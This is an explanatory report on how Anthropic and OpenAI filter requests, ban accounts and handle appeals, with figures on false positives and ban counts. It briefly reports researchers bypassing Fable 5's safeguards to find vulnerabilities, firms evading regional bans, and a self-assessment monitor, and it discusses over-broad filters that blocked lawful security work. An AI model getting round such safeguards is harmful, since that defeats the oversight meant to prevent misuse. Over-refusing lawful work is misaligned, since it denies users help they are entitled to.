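When *v* is tiny, even a small *f* dominates the result. Developers often publish *c*, but it is a poor measure of the effect on lawful users, since a filter that blocked everything would score 100%. On ExploitBench, a set of hacking tasks, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average, so a filter may let part of a task through before it acts.

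Changing the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. The middle row below repeats the example, and the other two rows use equally hypothetical error rates:

| Threshold | Violations caught | Violations missed | Lawful requests flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (99% caught, 1% false alarms) | 990 | 10 | 99,990 | 1% |
| Middle (95% caught, 0.1% false alarms) | 950 | 50 | 9,999 | 9% |
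| High (70% caught, 0.01% false alarms) | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 41% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 250 more violations and blocks about 9,000 more lawful requests, or about 36 for each extra violation caught. Lowering it again catches only 40 more violations and blocks about 90,000 more lawful requests, or about 2,250 for each. Whether the second change is worthwhile depends on the harm. It would be absurd for catching essay cheating, but a developer could defend it for catching attempts to build a weapon that might kill thousands of people.

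A second check can raise the share of flags that are correct. Suppose a slower classifier re-examines the 10,949 flags from the middle row and confirms 95% of the correct ones and 10% of the mistaken ones. About 900 correct flags and 1,000 mistaken ones remain, so nearly half are now correct, but about 50 more violations are missed. The gain is smaller if both classifiers tend to make the same mistakes.

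Anthropic has published a false-positive rate for one of its detection methods, although that method does not block anything. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, in which Claude assesses the safety of the conversation after each of its responses, naming the type of harm, if any, and giving a priority score for human review. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a 1% false-positive rate.

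These figures measure agreement between two AI systems, which may share blind spots. In the hypothetical traffic above, a 1% false-positive rate would also produce about 100,000 mistaken flags alongside 780 correct ones. The method would therefore be a poor basis for automatic blocking, but it can still help reviewers decide what to read first. Zhang and colleagues report that since June it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

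The tolerable share of mistaken flags depends on what the developer does in response to a flag. If a developer banned every account in the middle row, and each request came from a different person, it would ban more than ten innocent people for every guilty one. Rerouting the requests instead would give the same people a weaker answer to one question.

### How the filters changed after launch

The first big change made the cybersecurity filter stricter. On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models. It had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities, in one case with code demonstrating an attack. The order barred access by foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

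Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and it described the work as routine defence. It still trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

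Anthropic loosened the biology filter in August. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data. In its tests, biology-related switches to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Users could now get Fable 5's help with lab results, symptoms and schoolwork. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

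In September Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that users of its coding tool would see about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity filter. Part of the drop came from a rule change that let the general public use Fable to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. Such a change reduces interventions even if the classifier is no more accurate. The announcement also describes the 60% as a fall in false positives, which is a different quantity.

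Neither percentage shows how many lawful requests the filters still catch without a starting rate for each subject. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says the company chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking. It also reports that the model's safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

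Filters can also miss violations when they are turned off, and a stricter threshold does not fix that. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that Anthropic had disclosed an 11-month gap in its biological safeguards, covering 133 million exchanges with contractors.

### Lawful work that the filters caught

Soon after the launch, Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, told the trade publication CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted his routine work, including incident response, attack detection and basic forensics. Anthropic's later table of categories lists incident response as benign, so at least some of this rerouting was an error by the company's own standard. Anthropic also noted that many users had called the safeguards "overly broad".

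*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a more systematic test than a single expert's experience, which cannot give an error rate. The tester sampled harmless multiple-choice questions across academic subjects from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions, and put them to Fable 5 through Anthropic's coding tool, with Opus 4.8 as a control. The tester then counted how many the filter blocked. Since every question is harmless, every block counts as a false alarm, and nobody has to judge the user's intent.

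Exam questions do not resemble ordinary traffic, which weakens this design. A high rate in virology would not mean that most users trigger the filter often. Anthropic can also retune the classifier without changing the model or its name, so an outside measurement from June is a poor guide to what a user would experience in December.

Anthropic's own benchmark results provide another estimate of how much the filters reduce performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. When Fable's filters intervened, an Opus model completed the task, so the gap of about five points remained even with a substitute's help. Chance differences between runs may explain some of the gap, but Anthropic says its safeguards probably lowered Fable's scores.

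Most of this friction seems to come from the filters rather than from Claude's own training. The June system card reports very low rates of refusal on harmless requests in areas covered by the usage policy, such as user wellbeing and bias. A developer can train an accommodating model and still frustrate its customers with a separate filter. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Joseph Perla, who runs a company that routes requests among AI models, had users who wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

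### Access for verified professionals

A penetration tester and a criminal may type the same words, so Anthropic also tries to establish who is asking. Its first such programme for Mythos-class models was Project Glasswing, which from April 2026 gave selected organisations an early version, Claude Mythos Preview, to secure their software. In June, members could move to Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

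Professionals can now apply to two further programmes. The Cyber Verification Program offers some Opus and Sonnet models with looser cybersecurity filters for defensive work, and Anthropic said in September that the programme would soon include Mythos models. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives researchers access to Mythos 5.1 with filters suited to professional research and leaves the other safeguards in place. Anthropic developed the access programme for Mythos 5.1's biology capabilities with the US government.

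Verification lets a developer keep a strict filter for the public while giving some experts access to the model. But it also makes the developer a licensing body that must judge credentials and decide whose work deserves access. As of September, only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, so a virologist in Nairobi would have had to use a weaker model, however good her credentials.

Approval for a programme does not help a user whose work falls outside it. The weaker models also have filters. Anthropic says that Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 may pass penetration-testing requests down to Opus 4.8. A request can therefore move down through more than one model before the user gets an answer.

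Large businesses raised a separate concern about privacy. At launch, Anthropic required them to let it keep all their traffic with Mythos-class models for 30 days so that it could detect attacks spread over many requests and reduce false positives. In September it announced an alternative in which the data would stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, and the customer's own staff would do any human review by default. A bank that chose this option, for example, would help enforce Anthropic's rules on its own employees.

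### Rules that users cannot break

People can break most written rules and argue about it afterwards. A driver who speeds to a hospital may persuade a court that she was right, and a researcher who breaks a usage policy can try to persuade the developer. A filter prevents this by making the forbidden act impossible, at least with that model. Critics of rules built into software object that this leaves no room for justified disobedience, even in cases the drafters never considered.

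Hospital technicians fighting an intruder in the hospital's network at night might want to test whether the route the intruder used is still open, which means attacking their own system. They have the owner's consent and break no law, but the filter classifies the request as high-risk and sends it to a weaker model. They could apply for verified access, but approval might arrive after the emergency is over.

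Users also cannot appeal a filter's block in the usual sense. They can edit the message and try again, or report a mistaken block to Anthropic, which says the reports help it narrow the safeguards. But the support page describes no process for deciding whether a particular block was justified, comparable to the review a banned user can request.

The main reply is that a filter restricts the user much less than a ban does. A researcher whose question goes to Opus 4.8 keeps her account and history and still gets an answer from a capable model. Filters also prevent harm that a later ban cannot undo, such as someone using the model to design a pathogen.

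The argument from prevention is strong for biological weapons and for attacks on power or water systems, where a single request that gets through could be catastrophic. It is weaker for the filter on distillation, because much of the damage is commercial and a court could in principle award compensation later. However, Anthropic also fears that rivals will release copied capabilities without safeguards.

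A filter's severity depends on what the user needs. A switch to a weaker model can amount to a refusal for a virologist who needs the strongest one, as can a block for a business that has not set up a substitute. Because filters affect far more people than bans do, even small harms can add up. A developer could reduce these harms without slowing the filter down by letting users contest a block afterwards, having a person review a sample of the complaints, and publishing the share of mistaken blocks for each subject.

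## Mass account bans: Anthropic's published figures, 2024 to 2026

A ban closes the whole account, while a filter blocks only one request. Anthropic has published the number of bans for each half-year from July 2024 to June 2026. Anthropic (2025) released the first count in February 2025, along with the number of appeals from banned users and the number of overturns, which are reviews that restored the account. Its updates of August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 kept the same format. The three columns on the right are calculated from Anthropic's rounded counts.

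| Half-year | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturns per 100 appeals | Overturns per 1,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 | 3.7 |

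Anthropic imposed about 14.6 million bans in these two years, 78% of them in the last six months. The daily average rose from about 7,900 in late 2025 to about 63,000 in early 2026. The share of bans that users appealed hardly changed, but the number of bans overturned rose about 25-fold, and the share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled.

The figures drew wide attention in China in October 2026, after a wave of complaints about bans. *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), from the technology outlet 新智元, concluded that appeals were close to useless because about nine in ten failed. A low success rate doesn't prove that, because a perfect reviewer would also reject nearly every appeal if nearly everyone who appealed had broken the rules.

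### Why these are not error rates

Neither the 10.6% nor overturns divided by bans (less than 0.4%) measures the share of bans that were mistaken.

Anthropic's figures count banned accounts, not people. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a single network reselling access to Claude that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and replaced each one it lost. An operator like that can add thousands of bans to the total and may never appeal, whereas someone who loses their only account adds one.

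The number of overturns also depends on how many wrongly banned users appeal and how often reviewers agree with them. Let *e* be the share of bans that are mistaken, *a* the share of wrongly banned users who appeal, and *r* the share of their appeals that succeed. If Anthropic never lifts a deserved ban, then:

overturns ÷ bans = *e* × *a* × *r*

Anthropic's figures give only the share of bans overturned on appeal, which was 0.37% in early 2026. If half of the wrongly banned users appealed and 80% of them won, Anthropic made about 105,000 mistaken bans, or 0.9% of all bans. If only 5% appealed and half of them won, it made about 1.7 million, or 15%. Both sets of assumptions fit the published counts.

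Some overturns may not correct a mistake. A reviewer might give a user a second chance, or the user might supply new information. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, the company disables accounts that show signs of use by someone under 18, and reinstates them if the user passes an age check run by the firm Yoti. Anthropic does not say whether it counts those reinstatements as overturns.

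An overturn may also concern a ban from an earlier half-year, since a user banned in December may get an answer in January. But delay alone is unlikely to explain the jump in 2026. At the previous success rate of 3.3%, the 398,000 new appeals would have produced about 13,000 overturns. To account for the other 29,000, more than half of the 52,000 appeals from late 2025 would have had to be undecided at the end of the year and then succeed.

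The rise to 10.6% could therefore mean that Anthropic made more mistakes, that its reviewers became more willing to admit them, or that it banned a different mix of users. Anthropic has not said which. It could estimate its error rate by having a second team review a random sample of bans, including bans that nobody appealed.

### What is known about the rise

Anthropic gives no reason for the nearly eightfold rise in bans. It also does not break the total down by rule, country or product, or separate paying customers from free users.

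Anthropic changed its description of the bans between August 2025 and January 2026. The earlier text mentioned only violations of the usage policy, while the later text adds violations of the consumer and commercial terms of service and the supported-regions policy. If the older counts left out bans for being in an unsupported region, they are not comparable with the newer ones. But the new description already accompanied the figure of 1.45 million for late 2025, so a change of definition at that point would not explain the rise that followed.

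Two known changes in enforcement also poorly match the timing. Anthropic introduced its rule against Chinese-controlled companies in September 2025 but banned only 1.45 million accounts in that half-year. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), Anthropic told investors it expanded its detection and enforcement systems in August and September 2026, after the period in question.

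Anthropic's growth makes the rise in bans even harder to interpret. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) gives quarterly revenue of $1.4 billion for the third quarter of 2025 and $11.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026, also about an eightfold increase. Revenue is a poor guide to the number of accounts, many of which are free. Without the number of open accounts in each half-year, an outsider cannot tell whether a typical user became more likely to be banned.

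According to the same articles, Anthropic estimated in the filing for its stock-market listing that customers who broke its rules accounted for 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, which works out at $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Anthropic earned that money before it restricted or closed the accounts. It warned investors that stricter enforcement could slow its growth and that some customers would return through replacement accounts. The company therefore has a financial reason to delay bans, at least for large customers. It did not name the customers or connect the estimate to its count of bans.

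Anthropic does give some detail on child safety. In early 2026 it sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, of which 12,614 came from matching uploads against known abuse images. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for abuse images not yet in any database, and 193 concerned conduct such as grooming or trafficking. Even if every report had led to a separate ban, child safety would account for 0.13% of all bans.

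These reports also show how a change in detection can alter a count. Anthropic listed 613 pieces of content for the first half of 2025, when it described only matching known images, and 5,005 for the second half, when it also described classifiers. The figure for 2026 counts reports instead of pieces of content. The 25-fold rise in the totals over a year is therefore not enough to show that abuse grew by that much.

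### Grounds for a ban

Anthropic's help page on appeals gives three grounds for banning an account: repeated violations of the usage policy, creation of the account from an unsupported location, and violations of the terms of service. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* adds a fourth ground, use by someone under 18. The word "repeated" may reassure users more than it should, because the consumer terms let Anthropic end access without notice after a single breach.

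Some of these grounds are unrelated to what a user asks Claude. 新智元 describes a user who lost an account 15 minutes after registering, before sending any message. If the report is accurate, the user's prompts cannot have caused the ban, but location or signs of bulk registration might have.

#### Location and passports

Russia and China are not on Anthropic's list of supported regions. Some people there connect through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides their location. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) mentions reports from early October that such users had been blocked.

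Meduza mainly covers a harder case, Russians who live abroad. In October 2026 several users wrote on Reddit, X and Telegram that Anthropic had asked them to prove their identity through Persona, a service that requires a photo of a document and a face scan. They said they uploaded Russian passports and lost their accounts at once. One said he lived in New Zealand, a supported country, on a four-year visa, and that Anthropic had charged him for a paid plan two days before the ban. Users in Georgia and Armenia described similar bans.

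The supported-regions policy does not mention nationality or citizenship. A passport is weak evidence of where its holder lives, so a system that treated a Russian passport as proof of residence in Russia would ban many people the written policy allows. That may be what happened, but the evidence is thin. People who passed the check with a Russian passport had little reason to post about it, and some users with Chinese passports passed. Anthropic had not commented when Meduza published its report.

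#### Ownership

Under the September 2025 rule, an organisation can also lose access if its owners control it from an unsupported region. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, regardless of where they operate or what their staff would prefer. According to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025), the rule was the first limit an American AI company had placed on sales to China.

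The rule was easy to get around. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*, which summarises a Financial Times investigation, reports that the Chinese financial company Ant gave employees corporate Claude accounts linked to its Singapore entity. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions used through VPNs. Other companies reached Claude through foreign subsidiaries and Microsoft's cloud service. These practices reportedly broke no American or Chinese law, so only Anthropic's terms prohibited them.

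Anthropic responded by looking for indirect signs, such as the time zone set on a user's computer, and by pursuing "transfer stations", services that relay requests through overseas accounts. A time zone is weak evidence, since a laptop set to Beijing time may belong to a traveller. Ordinary employees also may not know who owns their company. An engineer in Singapore who follows every rule on the use of Claude can still lose access because of who owns her employer.

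### When a whole organisation loses access

On April 17, 2026, Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, lost more than 60 Claude accounts at once. Its chief technology officer, Pato Molina, said the company had received no warning and had no idea which rule it had broken, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*. Employees lost their conversation histories and the connections they had built between Claude and other software.

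Molina complained on X in a post that spread widely, and Anthropic restored the accounts after 15 hours. He said the ban was apparently a false positive. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) noted that nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether it was responding to the appeal or to the bad publicity. The OECD's entry in its public monitor of AI incidents, *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026), classes the disruption as indirect but material harm.

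A less prominent company apparently had to wait longer. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, an employee of an agricultural technology firm, writing as alpinisme, said about 70 colleagues woke up to emails saying their accounts were suspended. Each email was addressed to one person and offered an individual appeal, so the employee first searched their own recent conversations for the cause. The colleagues realised that the whole company was affected only when they compared notes. A day and a half later they had no answer, although they had also written to an Anthropic employee who had joined the discussion of Belo's case.

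That firm also had a separate API account with the same administrators. The account kept working, and Anthropic sent a renewal bill for it the day after the suspension. But the ban covered the administrators' email addresses, so the firm could keep spending money on Claude while they could no longer see its usage or billing.

The employee objected that a single malicious or careless colleague could make everyone lose access. One reason to act against a whole organisation is that sometimes the organisation itself is the violator, as when a banned company buys accounts through a subsidiary. Closing one account would then achieve little. Another reason is that Anthropic's commercial terms make a business responsible for its users. If one employee is at fault, a developer can instead ask the customer to close that person's account, as OpenAI's 2025 business contract allowed.

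Organisations that compete with Anthropic can also lose access. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses* reports that Anthropic cut OpenAI off from its API in August 2025 for breaking Anthropic's competition clause.

Anthropic's help page now distinguishes a banned person from a member of an organisation that is "on hold" because of unusual activity. When such a member logs in, a screen lists the affected organisations and has a button to request a review. This screen would have spared the agricultural firm's employees some confusion. The word "organisation" can still mislead, because Anthropic's software also uses it for individual customers. The programmer hugodaniel, who was paying €220 a month, writes in *I was banned from Claude for scaffolding a CLAUDE.md file* that he learned of his ban from an error message that read "This organization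 has been disabled."

Bans on organisations make the published counts harder to interpret. Belo's case might have added 60 bans, one appeal and 60 overturns to the totals, or one of each. If Anthropic counts each restored account as an overturn but a single appeal covers all of them, dividing overturns by appeals does not give a success rate.

### The notice and the appeal

In its notice to Belo, Anthropic wrote that its automated systems had detected "a high volume of signals associated with your account" that broke the usage policy. It said its team had reviewed the signals, it had revoked access, and Belo could appeal through a form. Anthropic did not identify the rule, the conversation or the date in the notice. In October, Meduza quoted a nearly identical letter that a banned user in Georgia had posted online, which suggests that Anthropic uses a standard text.

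If the statement about human review means that someone looks closely at each account, it is hard to reconcile with the number of bans. At two minutes per account, reviewing 63,000 bans a day would take more than 260 people working eight hours each, seven days a week. Anthropic's staff may instead review batches of similar accounts, or the company may send this notice to only some of the people it bans.

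A banned user who doesn't know which rule they are accused of breaking can do little more than protest their innocence. The agricultural firm's employee wondered whether conversations about fertiliser, which can be an ingredient of explosives, or about GPS satellites had triggered the ban. Developers are justified in withholding the signals they use to detect violations, because people who evade bans for a living would use that information to avoid the next one. This is a much weaker reason for withholding the name of the rule, since an operator of fraudulent accounts already knows what he did.

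To appeal, users must log in with the banned account and fill in a form, which Anthropic's safeguards team reviews. The company warns that answers are taking longer than usual. It received about 2,200 appeals a day in early 2026, so reviewing each one even briefly requires a sizeable staff.

新智元 collected users' complaints about the appeals process. One user appealed three times and never learned a specific reason for the ban. A developer whose paid account was closed on October 3 received a rejection that cited only a usage policy violation, and when he tried again, Anthropic told him the decision was final. Others reported that the appeal page no longer offered a form and instead showed a message that their account would remain closed. These complaints give only one side, and some of the users may have broken the rules, but an explanation would be useful even to a user who deserved the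 ban.

Anthropic lets all banned users delete their accounts, and they can export their data without contacting support. Anthropic may restrict what they can download, depending on the violation. This restriction is easy to defend when the account contains abuse images or instructions for a weapon. For most people the export probably matters more than the appeal in the short run, because it lets them take their past work to another service. The export saves the text of old conversations, but it would not restore the working connections to other software that Belo's employees also lost.

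Users can also dispute a warning by email. Anthropic bases warnings to API customers on how much forbidden use it detects across the whole account. A business with thousands of end users may therefore get a warning for their combined behaviour, but it has a chance to act before it loses access.

### Comparing developers

Bans, appeals and overturns would be useful figures for every AI developer to publish, but the totals alone would not be enough to rank developers. A developer with more users will ban more accounts, and one that detects fraudulent registrations early may never count them as accounts. A fair comparison would also need the number of active accounts, the grounds for the bans and a shared definition of an overturn.

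Google's bulk restoration of accounts on Antigravity, its coding tool, shows why the definition of an overturned ban matters. A reply in *Suspended from Antigravity & Gemini Code Assist*, a support thread started by vrbarros on Google's forum, announced a "system-wide automated unban for all affected accounts" but did not give the number of accounts. Restoring accounts in bulk is better for users than making each of them fill in a form, because it also corrects mistakes for people who never appealed. But a developer that counted only successful appeals would leave those corrections out of its figures, and one that counted every restored account could report more overturns than appeals.

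European law requires developers to publish some figures in a set format, but these do not fill the gaps in Anthropic's global count. Anthropic's first European report covers May to December 2025, which does not match the half-year periods of its global count. The report covers only the features of Claude.ai that fall under the Digital Services Act, and Anthropic said the official templates do not always suit a service like Claude.

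## Mistaken bans and appeals: OpenAI's suspensions of June 2026

On June 5, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had suspended some accounts by mistake. It restored them in bulk, as Google did on Antigravity, so many of the people affected probably got back in without winning an appeal. Others who lost their accounts around the same date said they had done nothing wrong, but OpenAI rejected their appeals and told them the decision was final. American users among them can still go to arbitration or a small-claims court, though the contract limits what either can award.

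### June 5, hour by hour

The incident first looked like a login fault. OpenAI reported degraded service for logging in and for Codex, its coding agent. Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) reproduces the company's status updates with their times:

| Time (UTC) | OpenAI's update |
|---|---|
| June 5, 13:26 | It is investigating the problem |
| 14:20 | It has identified the problem and is working on a fix |
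| 15:19 | An issue caused incorrect suspensions, and it is restoring access |
| 16:09 | Resolved: all services have recovered |
| 19:09 | It has restored access but is still working on subscriptions and credits |
| 20:53 | All affected users should have received an email |
| 21:19 | It is finding more affected users |
| June 6, 06:16 | Resolved: it has restored and emailed the wrongly suspended users |

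OpenAI listed login and Codex as operational again at 15:19, in the same update that disclosed the suspensions. That was true for people with working accounts, but the company did not report that it had restored the suspended ones until almost four hours later. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) gives a duration of 2 hours and 42 minutes, ending at the first "resolved" notice. Pingoru gives 16 hours and 50 minutes, ending at the second notice. Both trackers class the incident as minor. Status pages are designed to show whether a service is running, so they are a poor record of an error that locks out some users completely and does not affect anyone else.

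OpenAI also announced the mistake on X, according to PulseAugur's *OpenAI suspends user accounts by mistake*. In its status entry, OpenAI explained only that "an issue" had caused the suspensions. The company did not disclose how many accounts it had suspended, when the mistaken suspensions began, which rule it had accused people of breaking, or whether it compensated anyone for lost time.

The cause affects how completely OpenAI could correct the error. If a faulty script had closed a known list of accounts, the company could have reopened every account on the list. If a classifier had become too strict, someone would have had to decide which of its bans were wrong, and could have missed some. OpenAI found more affected users half an hour after it said everyone should have received an email, so it apparently did not have a complete list at first.

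### The people who stayed banned

Some users complained on OpenAI's forum that the bulk correction had missed them. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, Madbaron (2026) wrote that, as an American in the Baltics, they woke up before most people in the United States, found their account banned and appealed at once. An automatic reply upheld the ban. Madbaron believed that OpenAI later restored the accounts of everyone who had waited, but not of those who had already lost an appeal. In an email Madbaron quoted, OpenAI's support team said it could not review a final decision again, and acknowledged that this was frustrating for anyone whose appeal came before "a broader fix".

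If Madbaron's theory is right, the users who followed the official procedure fastest did worst, and OpenAI could have avoided that by rechecking every appeal it had rejected during the incident. But an employee replied on the forum that Madbaron's ban came a day before the mass suspension and that a specialised team had reviewed the case manually. Madbaron's recollection that the ban was "probably on Thursday" fits this, because June 5 was a Friday. But the one-day gap doesn't rule out a common cause, since OpenAI's timeline starts when the company began to investigate, which may be later than the first mistaken suspension.

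In *Account Deactivated*, another user, rvarella, reported receiving a ban notice on June 5 itself. An employee confirmed a known issue and suggested appealing again. When rvarella replied that the system would not accept another appeal, the employee wrote that the appropriate team had reviewed the account and the outcome was unchanged. OpenAI would give no further information about the decision, and the employee closed the thread.

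rvarella may have been banned for a reason unrelated to the error, even though the date matches. A large developer bans people for ordinary reasons every day, and some of them will deny having broken a rule. People whose appeals failed also had more reason to post on the forum than people who got their accounts back. For both reasons, these threads can't show how often OpenAI left a mistaken ban in place. The employees' replies are stronger evidence about the procedure, because they confirm that OpenAI treats some rejections as final and declines to explain them.

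### The complaints of June 25

On June 25, cucumberEl wrote in *Reports of Widespread False-Positive Account Suspensions* that OpenAI had suspended their account that day without warning, four days after their subscription of more than three years renewed. According to the post, every appeal received an automated reply, and many people on X and the forum described similar suspensions. An employee moved the matter to a private support case without confirming or denying a mistake.

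OpenAI acknowledged a different error on June 25. *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (OpenAI, 2026) reported wrongly cancelled subscriptions but did not mention suspended accounts. OpenAI marked the problem as resolved about ten hours later.

The two problems may have had a common cause, since the mistaken suspensions on June 5 also disrupted subscriptions. OpenAI listed login among the affected services on June 25, which is consistent with people being unable to get into their accounts. But a cancelled subscription would not explain why OpenAI rejected cucumberEl's appeals against a suspension. On the public evidence, OpenAI admitted wrongful suspensions on June 5 but only wrongful cancellations on June 25.

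### From the warning to the final refusal

Suppose a translator in Ohio pays $20 a month for ChatGPT, and OpenAI mistakenly closes her account four days after she renews.

A user may get a warning before a ban. According to OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?*, the company sends warnings over harmful content, attempts to get around its safety systems, and misuse such as spam, shared API keys or abnormal usage patterns. The account stays open after a warning, and the user can appeal the warning. A user who ignores the warning may lose the account. But OpenAI warns users only about some violations, and its terms do not require it to warn anyone before a ban.

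OpenAI then emails the user a notice with a link for appeals. Its help page on closed accounts lists five grounds: violations of the usage policies, breaches of the terms, suspected break-ins, repeated violations after warnings, and failure to complete an identity check. A break-in or an unfinished identity check doesn't mean that the user misused the model, and the user can often fix either problem. In Italy, for example, users have 60 days to complete an age check. If they miss the deadline, OpenAI disables the account only until they complete the check.

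The notice may name the type of violation. *Declaration of Jane Doe* (Doe, 2026), a sworn statement in a lawsuit against OpenAI, describes an email telling Doe's former boyfriend that the company had closed his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. OpenAI's notice to rvarella also seems to have included an accusation, because rvarella denied it. A category is more information than Anthropic's notice gave Belo, but it may not be enough for a defence. If OpenAI accused the translator of weapons activity, she could not tell whether the trigger was a thriller she was translating, a chemistry manual, or someone else using her password.

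She can appeal through the link or, if she cannot open the email, through a form on OpenAI's website. OpenAI asks for her user and organisation IDs, relevant context about her use, and the steps she has taken to resolve the problem. Most of the other details it requests concern unauthorised card charges. Those details would help if someone had stolen her account, but not if OpenAI had misread her work. The company says it will review the appeal and respond "as promptly as possible", but it sets no deadline. It also does not promise to give reasons or to assign a reviewer who had no part in the ban.

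The forum users doubted that anyone had read their appeals. A fast, standard reply is weak evidence that nobody did, because an employee may review a case and then send a template. Outsiders also can't easily check the assurance that a specialised team reviewed Madbaron's case. OpenAI could settle most of these doubts by adding a sentence to each refusal saying what the reviewer had looked at. Human review helps only if the reviewer examines the user's conversations or explanation, since someone who looks only at the same flags as the software will tend to repeat its mistakes.

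After a final refusal, support staff cannot override the decision or start another review. Under OpenAI's terms, users appeal by contacting the support team, so the translator may spend weeks writing to people who cannot help her. OpenAI itself can still reverse a decision. According to Doe, it upheld the ban on her former boyfriend in August 2025 but lifted it a day later. She swore that he then kept producing false psychological profiles of her and sent them to her family, friends and colleagues. A developer can therefore also cause harm by lifting a ban it should have kept.

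The translator can request a copy of her data through OpenAI's Privacy Portal, where the employee directed rvarella, to recover her saved work. A banned user has good reason to make this request immediately, since it does not depend on winning the appeal.

### Arbitration, small claims and court

OpenAI's current terms send most disputes with American consumers to arbitration, where a neutral private decision-maker replaces the judge and jury. Before starting arbitration, the translator must try to settle the dispute informally by filling in OpenAI's form, *Informal Dispute Resolutions*. If the two sides have not reached agreement within 60 days, either can begin arbitration. During those 60 days, either side can insist on a settlement conference, and the legal deadline for bringing a claim is paused. One of the details requested on the form is in her account's organisation settings, which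 she may no longer be able to open.

National Arbitration and Mediation, a private company, would run the case. A retired judge or a lawyer licensed in California would hear and decide it alone, by video if possible. OpenAI promises not to seek its legal costs unless the arbitrator finds the claim frivolous, which removes one of the main financial risks for a user who loses.

She could have opted out of arbitration within 30 days of opening the account, but few people are likely to think about a future lawsuit in their first month with a chatbot. When OpenAI changes its arbitration terms, users get another 30 days to reject the change, but those who reject it are still bound by the last version they accepted.

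The terms also prohibit class actions, in which one person sues on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. The nearest substitute after an event like that of June 5 is batch arbitration. If at least 25 people with the same or similar lawyers file similar claims within 90 days of one another, the arbitration company groups them into batches of up to 50. Each batch has one arbitrator, one hearing and one set of fees. Batching makes small claims cheaper to bring, but anyone who doesn't file gets nothing, whereas a class action can compensate people who never hired a lawyer.

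Small-claims court is probably the translator's best option if she wants money. She can skip both the 60-day wait and arbitration, and such courts are designed for people without lawyers. But OpenAI's terms require lawsuits to be filed in San Francisco, and it is unclear whether the exception for small claims lets her file in Ohio instead.

A user who wants her account back mostly cannot sue in an ordinary court unless she opted out of arbitration or can show that the arbitration clause does not bind her. OpenAI has more freedom in the disputes it is most likely to bring, because the terms let either side go straight to court for an order to stop unauthorised use or abuse of the services. OpenAI could use that exception against someone who evades a ban, but it does not cover a user's claim to have her account restored.

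### What a wrongly banned user could recover

To win a contract claim, the translator would have to prove that OpenAI broke the agreement. The terms only require the company to "determine" that it has grounds for closing an account, so OpenAI could argue that it met this requirement even if its determination was wrong. Her best answer is that California law, which governs the contract, adds a duty of good faith and fair dealing to every agreement, so a party with discretion has to use it honestly and fairly.

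OpenAI's June 5 announcement would help some users make this argument, because the company called the suspensions incorrect. But it would most help users who got their accounts back, and they lost little. OpenAI also disclaims any promise of uninterrupted service, which makes it harder to sue over a lockout of less than a day. Users who are still banned have lost more, but OpenAI has not admitted that it was wrong to suspend their accounts.

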